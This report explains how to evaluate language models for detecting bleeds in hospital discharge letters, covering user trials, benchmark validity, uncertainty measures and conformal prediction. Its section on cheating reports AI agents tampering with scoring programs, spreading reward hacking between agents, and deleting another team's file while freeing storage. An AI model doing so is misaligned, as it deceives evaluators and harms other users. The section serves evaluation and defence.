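Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Each participant had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions that influenced the choice. Three doctors wrote and revised the ten scenarios until they all agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

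The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers registered the design and analysis of the human experiment before they started.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing what to do than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

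People often left out symptoms in their conversations with the models. In a random selection of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, far less often than when they had the whole scenario.

Participants then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

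Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Exam questions on the same conditions were also poor predictors of how people would do. A team therefore can't use another model in place of its nurses when testing.

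The data come from August to October 2024, and the three models are far weaker than those available in late 2026. Newer models might ask better questions, but they would still depend on what people chose to tell them. The participants were not ill, so they had less reason to be careful than a frightened patient would. But the finding about test design doesn't depend on the exact scores. Good results from a model given complete information did not guarantee good results for its users.

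Trials with medically trained users have had mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, whose median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians working without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, from September 2026, cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work suggesting that training in using AI increases the benefit.

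*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial from March 2026, found a much larger effect. Half of the 68 students worked with a language model and half without one. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. On a case of a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The students had more to gain than experienced physicians, and they had enough training to describe a case properly, which may explain part of the difference from the Oxford trial. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, published in June 2026, still describes the evidence on clinicians as limited and mixed.

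The letter study avoids one of the problems in the Oxford trial because the model receives the whole letter rather than someone's description of it. But the nurses still have to judge the model's answers, and they may trust them too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions and included more errors than a good system would make, so the effect may differ in size in ordinary practice.

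A model can also make reviewers more accurate. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026), the study closest to the letter team's, reviewers searched clinical notes for skin reactions to drugs that act on the immune system. With help from language models, their F1 score rose from 0.77 to 0.88, their agreement with each other rose from 0.50 to 0.82 (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and they took about half as long. The higher agreement is weaker evidence than the higher accuracy, because reviewers who all defer to the same model will agree even when it is wrong.

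The letter team can measure this effect by giving the same flagged letters to two groups of nurses, only one of which sees the model's verdict and the sentence it quoted. Clinicians have already established the reference answers, so the team can count how many false alarms each group accepts. At the highest error rates the team will tolerate, the model flags 185 of every 1,000 letters, and 90 of those are false alarms. If nurses who see the model's verdict confirm every real bleed among the flagged letters but also accept one false alarm in five, the final count will be 113 bleeds instead of 100.

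## Do benchmark scores count as evidence for a particular use?

The letter team may need 255 hours of clinicians' time to find out whether one model is good enough. Developers publish each new model's scores on many benchmarks, and anyone can look them up for free. The team would save a lot of work if those scores could replace some of the reading.

Suppose a model gets 95% on a medical licensing exam, and someone argues that it will therefore be good at finding major bleeds in discharge letters. The argument depends on three assumptions. First, the model worked out its answers as the examiners intended. Second, the exam measures medical understanding. Third, finding major bleeds in the letters requires that understanding and nothing that the exam leaves out. If any of these assumptions is false, the score is weak evidence of how well the model will do with the letters.

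### Leaked questions

A model's developers may have trained it on public text that includes the benchmark's questions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, consider this *contamination* likely even when developers act in good faith. They also say that scores can rise faster than the underlying ability, even if no model has memorised a question, because the many researchers competing on a benchmark keep the techniques that happen to suit it.

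One way to detect contamination is to change the questions. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2024 study that altered the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and found that the performance of 51 models fell by an average of 39.4%. Some of the altered problems may also have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. Writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty is more informative. When researchers did something like this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores dropped significantly, and Bean and colleagues think contamination was probably the reason.

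A model can also find the answers during the test. NIST uses the term *solution contamination* when an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the real setting, and gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix software bugs. Both kinds of contamination can affect a licensing exam whose old questions are widely available online.

### Scores won by cheating

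An agent, which takes actions on a computer as well as writing answers, may be able to cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, with results for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

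The test counts several kinds of misconduct. Tampering with the scoring program would directly inflate a benchmark score. Another example Faisal describes is serious but different: an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using. Given the 62.8% rate, people should therefore check how the model got its score on any test where it could have cheated, but they shouldn't conclude that nearly two-thirds of its other results are false.

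A low rate is only partly reassuring, because the rate depends heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A model could therefore behave well in Gray Swan's scenarios and still cheat on a harder benchmark.

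Evaluators can make cheating harder and look for it afterwards. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment cut the cheating rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the models' success at the tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions for cheating. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the search may miss cases.

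A model that receives one letter and returns "yes" or "no" has few ways to cheat. But if the team ran it as an agent with access to the study's files, it might find the clinicians' answers or look up the diagnosis codes instead of reading the letter. The team should store both where the agent can't access them.

### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

*Construct validity* is how well a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers try to measure traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Researchers can't observe "reasoning" in a language model directly either, so they can only set tasks that seem to require it and count the correct answers.

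Bean and colleagues reviewed how well designers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, for benchmarks of language models. After automated screening, 29 experts selected 445 papers and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of papers |
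|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of it | 53.4% |
| Chose at least some questions by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even when a definition was given, nearly half the time it covered a disputed concept, such as harmlessness. Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

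These percentages are approximate. A single expert assessed most of the papers, and chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52 on the 46 papers that two experts assessed. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference presentation. Still, errors of a few points would not change the overall pattern.

The choice of questions can undermine a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark. Contestants may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can solve the same problems with larger numbers. Other tests accidentally measure extra skills. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a model that knows the answer may lose marks for presenting it wrongly.

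The letter team's own test largely avoids the problem. Its questions are a random sample of the letters the model will read, so the test doesn't try to measure an abstract ability.

### From the ability to the use

Even a sound test of medical understanding may omit something that the letters require. Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which models did well on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US licensing exam, but had significant difficulty with more complex clinical scenarios modelled on medical students' practical exams. A multiple-choice question usually presents a short case and a few possible answers, while a discharge letter may run to several pages, mention an old bleed before a new one, and record the new one only as a transfusion.

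A low score can mislead too. A model could fail questions about rare diseases and still reliably identify that a patient received two units of blood. If the team rejected every model with a mediocre exam score, it might reject a cheaper one that was good enough.

### Measuring tasks and models on the same scales

These objections apply to using a single score to summarize what a model can do. A more ambitious approach is to work out which abilities each task requires and how much of each a model has. Evaluators could then measure a model once and predict how well it would do on many tasks, including new ones. This would be valuable for general-purpose models because running a clinical reading study for every use would be too expensive.

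*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of this kind, called ADeLe. It has 18 scales, each describing what a question demands at every level from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and finding specific details in a text, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A separate measure covers how hard the answer is to guess.

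GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, because rating them by hand would have been too slow. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's agreement with their decisions averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.70 good.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each scale, they estimated each model's ability, which is the level at which it would get half of the questions right. They used only questions that made no greater demand on any other scale. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning should get about half of the level 4 questions right, more at level 3, and fewer at level 5.

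The method can explain why one model's scores vary so much between tests that are said to measure the same thing. A small DeepSeek model got 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both tests' designers say they test mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question is at level 2 for quantitative reasoning and level 1 for logical reasoning, while the OlymMATH questions are at around level 4, and sometimes 5. The model's abilities were 4.5 and 4.3 respectively, well above the levels GSM8K requires but often too low for OlymMATH Hard.

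Zhou and colleagues also used the scales to check construct validity. They expected a benchmark to contain a wide range of levels for the abilities its designers named, and low levels for all others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria. In a later summary of 14 of them, the ADeLe Team found that the designers of nine had named none of the abilities that the questions mainly tested.

One of the nine, MedCalcBench, contains medical calculations based on patient notes. According to Zhou and colleagues, it mainly tests whether a model can find details in the text, which would make it more relevant to the letter study than its name suggests. However, this result depends on debatable choices. The benchmark's designers said it tests the extraction of patient details, but Zhou and colleagues translated that description into scales for knowledge and quantitative reasoning only. The average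 level for finding details was also 2.0, exactly the minimum Zhou and colleagues had set. Their verdict on the benchmark is therefore probably too harsh.

### How well do the scales predict success?

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They compared this program with a language model trained to make the same prediction from the question's text. They tested both on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training, and on entire benchmarks left out of the training.

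The table gives a ranking score and a gap for each method. The ranking score is the probability that a question the model got right received a higher prediction than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The gap is the average difference between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points. Both are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

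| Questions from | Ranking score, using ratings | Ranking score, using text | Gap, using ratings | Gap, using text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 | 4 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2 | 8 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 4 | 12 |

The ratings have a clear advantage on unfamiliar material, where a team would most need a prediction. But even a 4-point gap is too large for the letter study. The team can accept a miss rate of 5%, so a prediction of 4% is of little use if the true rate could easily be 8%.

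The ranking score could still help the team decide which letters a nurse should reread. Suppose errors are rare, and the predictions for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width. With a ranking score of 0.75, nurses who reread the 20% of letters with the highest predicted risk would see about 55% of the errors, compared with 20% if they picked the same number of letters at random. With a score of 0.84, they would see about 71%.

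The real benefit would probably be smaller. The published scores combine very different tasks, on which GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% to 99%, and some of the program's success must come from recognising which tasks are hard. Knowing that would not help with the letters, which all involve the same question. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, overstates the method's precision by describing the predictions as about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure appears to be the predictions' ranking score on familiar tasks.

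Predictions for stronger models may also be less reliable. In an earlier version of the paper, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), the ranking score for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The researchers suggest that there were too few very hard questions to show where such models fail. Models available in late 2026 are far more capable than o1, so they would probably get nearly all the easier questions right. Their remaining errors on the letters might depend on something the scales don't cover, such as one hospital's unusual template.

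The predictions also don't prove that models have 18 separate abilities. In the earlier version, a program using only six of the scales predicted almost as well. The ADeLe Team now says that the initial choice of abilities matters less than checking whether they predict real results.

The ADeLe Team notes that the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, whose scale can shift as Epoch adds models and tests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published its own ability scales in 2025, but experts assign each model's level instead of calculating it from test results. *Scales++* (2025) uses ratings like those in ADeLe to select a small set of questions that can stand in for a larger benchmark. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since it developed the first version of ADeLe, and has asked other researchers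 to help write new versions.

### What the letter team can do with the scores

Benchmarks are most safely used to choose which models to test. If ten models are available, the team can discard those that are bad at finding details in long documents, after checking that the answer format alone didn't cause the low scores. A mistake at this stage might exclude a better or cheaper model, but it can't let an unacceptable one through, because the chosen model still has to pass the test on the team's own letters. Choosing one candidate in advance also avoids testing several and keeping whichever happens to pass.

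The team can also use ability ratings to decide where to look for errors. It could have a language model rate each letter for length and for how hard the details are to find, then sample the difficult letters more heavily. If the team weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling, the estimate remains valid even if the ratings are poor, although the team may then need to read more letters for the same precision.

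Using benchmark results to reduce the local test is riskier. Suppose a benchmark consists of discharge letters from another hospital, including 300 that record a major bleed under the same definition, and the team's frozen system finds all 300. The team might count each one as a tenth of a bleed from its own letters, so that the 300 replace 30 of the 59 it needs. Its clinicians would then have to find only 29 bleeds, in about 290 letters instead of 590, which would save about 50 hours.

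If the other hospital's letters are a poor guide, the team has run a weaker test. A model that misses 5% of the bleeds in the team's own letters would have about a 23% chance (0.95²⁹) of finding all 29, instead of less than 5%. The team therefore needs a good reason for the weight it gives the benchmark and must choose that weight before it sees the results.

The best reason to reduce the local test would be a record of earlier models whose results on the benchmark closely matched their results on the team's letters. The benchmark should also use the same question and definition, and letters that the developer could not have trained on. A licensing exam meets none of these conditions, so a score of 95% on it should not reduce the local test at all. Even with a suitable benchmark, saving 50 hours would be hard to justify if the model were the only reader and regulators were going to act on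 the bleeding rate.

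## Can the uncertainty of a single answer be measured and bounded?

Suppose the model passes the team's own test. In a batch of 1,000 letters it marks 815 "no" and misses 5 bleeds among them, so each "no" has on average about a 0.6% chance of being wrong. But that chance varies widely between letters. One letter states that the patient had no bleeding, while another mentions a falling haemoglobin and a transfusion without explaining either. If 50 of the 815 letters were of this vaguer kind and contained 4 of the 5 missed bleeds, a "no" on one of them would have an 8% chance of being wrong, compared with about 0.1% for the other 765.

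A nurse who knew which 50 letters to read could find most of the missed bleeds in an afternoon. The team can't identify those letters from the error rate in a random sample, so it needs a measure of uncertainty for each answer.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Researchers traditionally divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training can't remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and better training can reduce it. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, consider this division too crude for language models. They trace uncertainty to the input, the model's weights, the probabilities it calculates for the next token, and the procedure that picks one. Uncertainty in the input or the weights carries through to the later stages.

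The letter team can use a more practical division, because different causes call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous letter | "Given blood", with no number of units | Transfusion records |
| Gap in the model's knowledge | An abbreviation that the model misreads | A glossary in the prompt, or a better model |
| Random word choice | "Yes" on 14 runs out of 20 | The majority answer from several runs |
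| Unfamiliar kind of letter | A layout that appeared in none of the test letters | A human reader |

Unfamiliar letters are especially awkward because, as Ou and colleagues note, a model may answer confidently and wrongly on material unlike its training data.

### Signals of uncertainty

The most direct signal of uncertainty is the model's *token probabilities*. Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token it could write next. If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", the team can read off the probability of each. For a longer answer, the team can average the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens.

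This works less well for long answers because the same meaning can take many forms. A model may be unsure whether to write "haemorrhage" or "bleed" even when the meaning is not in doubt. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) adds that token probabilities alone cannot separate noise in the data from the model's ignorance. Another problem arises when the model writes out its reasoning first. Once it has written "so there was no major bleed", its answer is almost certain to be "no", whatever doubts appeared earlier.

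Many commercial models don't provide their token probabilities, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). Users of those models can ask for a *stated confidence*, such as "82% sure". Some prompts ask the model to reason before it gives the number. Others ask for several possible answers with a probability for each, which can reduce overconfidence. Asking for a stated confidence takes little computation, but Wang and Zhang warn that the number may reflect a communication style the model learned in training and can change with the wording of the prompt.

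Another option is to ask the same question repeatedly, with random word choice turned on, and measure how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 answers are "yes", the team can treat that answer as less certain than a unanimous one. Some methods also reword the question between runs. Twenty runs cost about twenty times as much as one, which matters when there are a hundred thousand letters.

Agreement is harder to measure when the answers are sentences. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes *semantic entropy*, a method that groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if an auxiliary model classifies each as implying the other. The method then calculates the entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Farquhar and colleagues published a well-known version in 2024.

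Suppose the team asks where a patient bled. Six of ten answers mean the stomach, in six different wordings, three mean the duodenum, and one gives the source as unknown. The entropy is:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The semantic entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all mean the same and about 2.30 if they all mean different things. A method that compared only wording would also give about 2.30 for ten differently worded answers, even if some meant the same. For a yes-or-no question, grouping answers by meaning only separates "yes" from "no", so semantic entropy adds little to a count of how many times each answer appears.

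Finally, a researcher with access to the model's weights can train a *probe*, a small program that uses the numbers inside the network to predict whether an answer is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found signals of correctness in a model's internal activity. A team that rents its model can't see those numbers. Even with access, it would need many examples of errors to train the probe, and 1,000 letters contain only about 5 missed bleeds.

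### Scoring the confidence

A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the share of answers that are correct, so about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right. Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. A model that is right on 80% of letters and gives 80% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a nurse decide which letters to reread.

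The *Brier score* reflects both properties. For each answer, the evaluator subtracts the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong) from the stated probability and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Suppose three models each answer ten letters and get eight right.

| | Confidence in the 8 right answers | Confidence in the 2 wrong answers | Average confidence | Brier score |
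|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Model B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.18 |
| Model C | 95% | 40% | 84% | 0.03 |

The calculation for model A is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.16. Model B does worse because it is overconfident. Model C does best by far because a nurse could find both errors by rereading the two letters where its confidence was low, even though its average confidence is 4 points too high.

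A model cannot improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating its confidence. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

### How current models do

The quality of stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, at 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidence levels were either close to 25% or above 80%.

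The questions were unusual, and a quarter of them couldn't be answered without special knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The scores are therefore weak evidence about discharge letters, but they show that a team can't assume a recent model is well calibrated. On chemistry questions, *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) found only one commercial model with close to perfect calibration, again Claude Opus 4.6, whose accuracy and average confidence were both 83.8%.

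A team that uses a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to reread can miss most of the errors if the model is poorly calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, a more recent model, on questions whose evidence the researchers had buried. The model stated at least 90% confidence in 118 of 123 answers. Its confidence in those 118 averaged 98%, but 81% of them were right. A team that reread only the answers below 90% would have checked 5, found 4 errors and missed about 22. Anthropic's Fable 5 was only mildly overconfident under the same conditions.

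A model's confidence estimates can be much too high and still rank its answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to settle, then try to settle them. After exclusions, 87 conjectures remained. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it settled 9 of them (10%), with proofs formalised in Lean. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% for every problem.

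However, the forecasts' ranking score was 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance. The 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more included 4 of the 9 successes. Mathematicians with limited computing time would have been wise to start with those 17.

A team can correct figures like these by replacing each stated confidence with the success rate measured at that level. For example, the model settled 3 of the 8 conjectures it rated between 80% and 89%, so a new forecast in that range might become 38%. Eight cases are too few for a reliable correction, and the model had chosen the problems itself. The letter team would need many answers at each level of confidence, including enough wrong ones.

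Measures based on agreement among a model's answers tend to do better than its stated confidence, though they take more computation. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on three families of models, and two methods that compare repeated answers did best overall. One measures how similar each answer is to the others, and the other estimates how many distinct meanings the answers contain. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models that take both images and text, and found that about 81% of stated confidences were the maximum possible, whether the answer was right or wrong. A method related to semantic entropy ranked answers best for 11 of the 12 models.

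Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods for estimating uncertainty from a model's outputs alone, using four models and four sets of questions, and found that none was best in every case. Methods that combine several signals did well under most conditions. The letter team would have to compare a few methods on its own development letters.

### Errors that repeat every time

Repeated sampling can't reveal a mistake that the model makes on every run. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a *self-consistent error*. In its tests, the model answered each question once with random word choice turned off and 15 times with it turned on. An error counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

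*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had a ranking score of 0.88 for errors that varied between runs and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for self-consistent errors. The lower score makes sense because self-consistent errors have the lowest possible entropy, while some correct answers vary a little. Self-consistent errors did not become less common in larger models.

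A model's answers can therefore agree strongly and still often be wrong. The same paper cites a study of GPT-4.1, an older model, on difficult science questions. The model was wrong 48% of the time on questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. In the paper's own experiments, reasoning before answering made errors more consistent.

In the letter study, a model that mistakes "haemorrhage in 2019" for a new bleed might do so on all 20 runs. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues that measuring uncertainty is not enough for errors of this kind, and that checking them may require outside information. For a missed bleed, that could come from a word search or a transfusion record. The team can find out how serious the problem is by counting how many of the missed bleeds that clinicians have found received a unanimous "no". If most did, running the model more times won't help.

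### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model could also decline to answer when it is uncertain, but the models in Matheson and colleagues' registry study rarely did. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways of training and testing models encourage guessing.

Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. They prove, for a simplified setting with error-free data and a calibrated model, that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly.

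Later training could teach the model to decline to answer, but the tests that developers care about discourage it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

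They propose telling the model how much a wrong answer will cost. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *L* points, the expected score for answering with a chance *p* of being right is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). This is better than the zero for declining only if:

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile when confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9.

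*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions while varying the stated stakes. The models declined to answer more often as the stakes rose, but not often enough. Under the scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

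The study also tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers are inconsistent. When the question didn't mention the scoring, this reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 if a point was deducted for each wrong answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that made the model more reliable.

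The argument about incentives is sound, but this experiment doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence those incentives cause, because nobody retrained the models under different scoring. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to answering that. Giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

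Current models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to assign microbes with invented names to groups and explicitly allowed the answer "NA". The share of responses that named a group anyway ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models. A model that answered "NA" to everything would have scored perfectly on this test, so a team also has to count how often a model declines questions it could have answered.

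The letter team can set its own threshold for calling in a nurse. If it considers one missed bleed as bad as 50 unnecessary readings, a nurse should read every letter with more than a 1 in 50 chance of recording a bleed. The probabilities must therefore be calibrated at around 2%, where the team will have few bleeds to check them against.

### From a score to a guarantee

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, avoids the need for calibrated probabilities. Instead of a single answer, it gives a set of possible answers, which for a letter could be "bleed", "no bleed" or both. The user chooses the coverage in advance, and the method sets a threshold that achieves it. In the *split* version, the examples that set the threshold are separate from those used to build the system. The letter team could proceed as follows:

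1. Freeze the system and draw letters at random. Clinicians read them until they have found 199 that record a major bleed.
2. For each of the 199, subtract the model's probability of a bleed from 1. A plainly described bleed might score 0.02, and a vague one 0.96.
3. Sort the scores and take the 190th smallest as the threshold.
4. Calculate the same score for each new letter. If it is no higher than the threshold, keep "bleed" among the possible answers.

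New letters that record a bleed will then keep "bleed" at least 95% of the time on average. If a new bleed letter and the 199 calibration letters all come from the same random process, the new letter's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The letter keeps "bleed" if its score is among the 190 smallest, which has a probability of 190/200, or 95%. Ties can only raise this figure. For other sample sizes and coverages, the team adds one to the number of calibration letters, multiplies by the coverage it wants, and rounds up to get the rank of the cutoff score.

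This argument doesn't depend on how the model works or whether its probabilities are calibrated. If token probabilities aren't available, the team can instead use the share of repeated runs in which the model answered "bleed".

Suppose the 190th smallest score is 0.93, so that a letter keeps "bleed" whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 7%. The team can set a threshold for "no bleed" in the same way, using letters without a bleed. It might allow 10% of those to lose the correct answer, and find that a letter should keep "no bleed" whenever the probability of a bleed is at most 40%. In a batch of 1,000 letters, the result might look like this:

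| Model's probability of a bleed | Answers kept | Letters with a bleed | Letters without a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7% | "No bleed" | 5 | 700 |
| 7% to 40% | Both | 10 | 110 |
| Above 40% | "Bleed" | 85 | 90 |

A nurse reads the 120 letters left with both answers. If the model separated the two kinds of letter very well, the thresholds could cross and leave some letters with neither answer. A nurse should read those too.

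The table also shows why "95%" is easy to misread. It means that 95 of the 100 letters that record a bleed keep the right answer. A letter that keeps only "bleed" is not 95% likely to record one, because 90 of the 175 such letters are false alarms. A team that wanted an accurate count would also have nurses read all 175, for a total of 295 letters out of 1,000, or set a stricter limit on false alarms.

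### What the guarantee leaves open

The calibration letters and the new letter must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 200 letters was equally likely. Drawing them all at random from the same population ensures this. The guarantee fails if clinicians choose only clear examples of bleeds for calibration, or if the team adjusts its prompt to suit the calibration letters. It also doesn't extend to a different population, such as another hospital's letters. Because clinicians decide which calibration letters record a bleed, the guarantee covers bleeds as those clinicians would identify them.

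The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the team could have drawn, but it will draw only one. With 199 bleeds, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and about 46% of sets give less than 95%. If the team wants more assurance about its own set, it can use the 195th smallest score instead of the 190th. This raises the average coverage to 97.5%, and by the binomial arithmetic used to plan the validation test, the chance that the true coverage is below 95% falls to about 3%. However, more letters keep "bleed", so nurses have more to read.

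Finding 199 bleeds would take about 1,990 random letters and 330 hours of clinicians' time. The method works with as few as 19 bleeds, and the threshold is then the highest of the 19 scores. The average coverage is still 95%, but the standard deviation rises to nearly 5 points, so a threshold from a single small set gives little assurance of coverage close to 95%.

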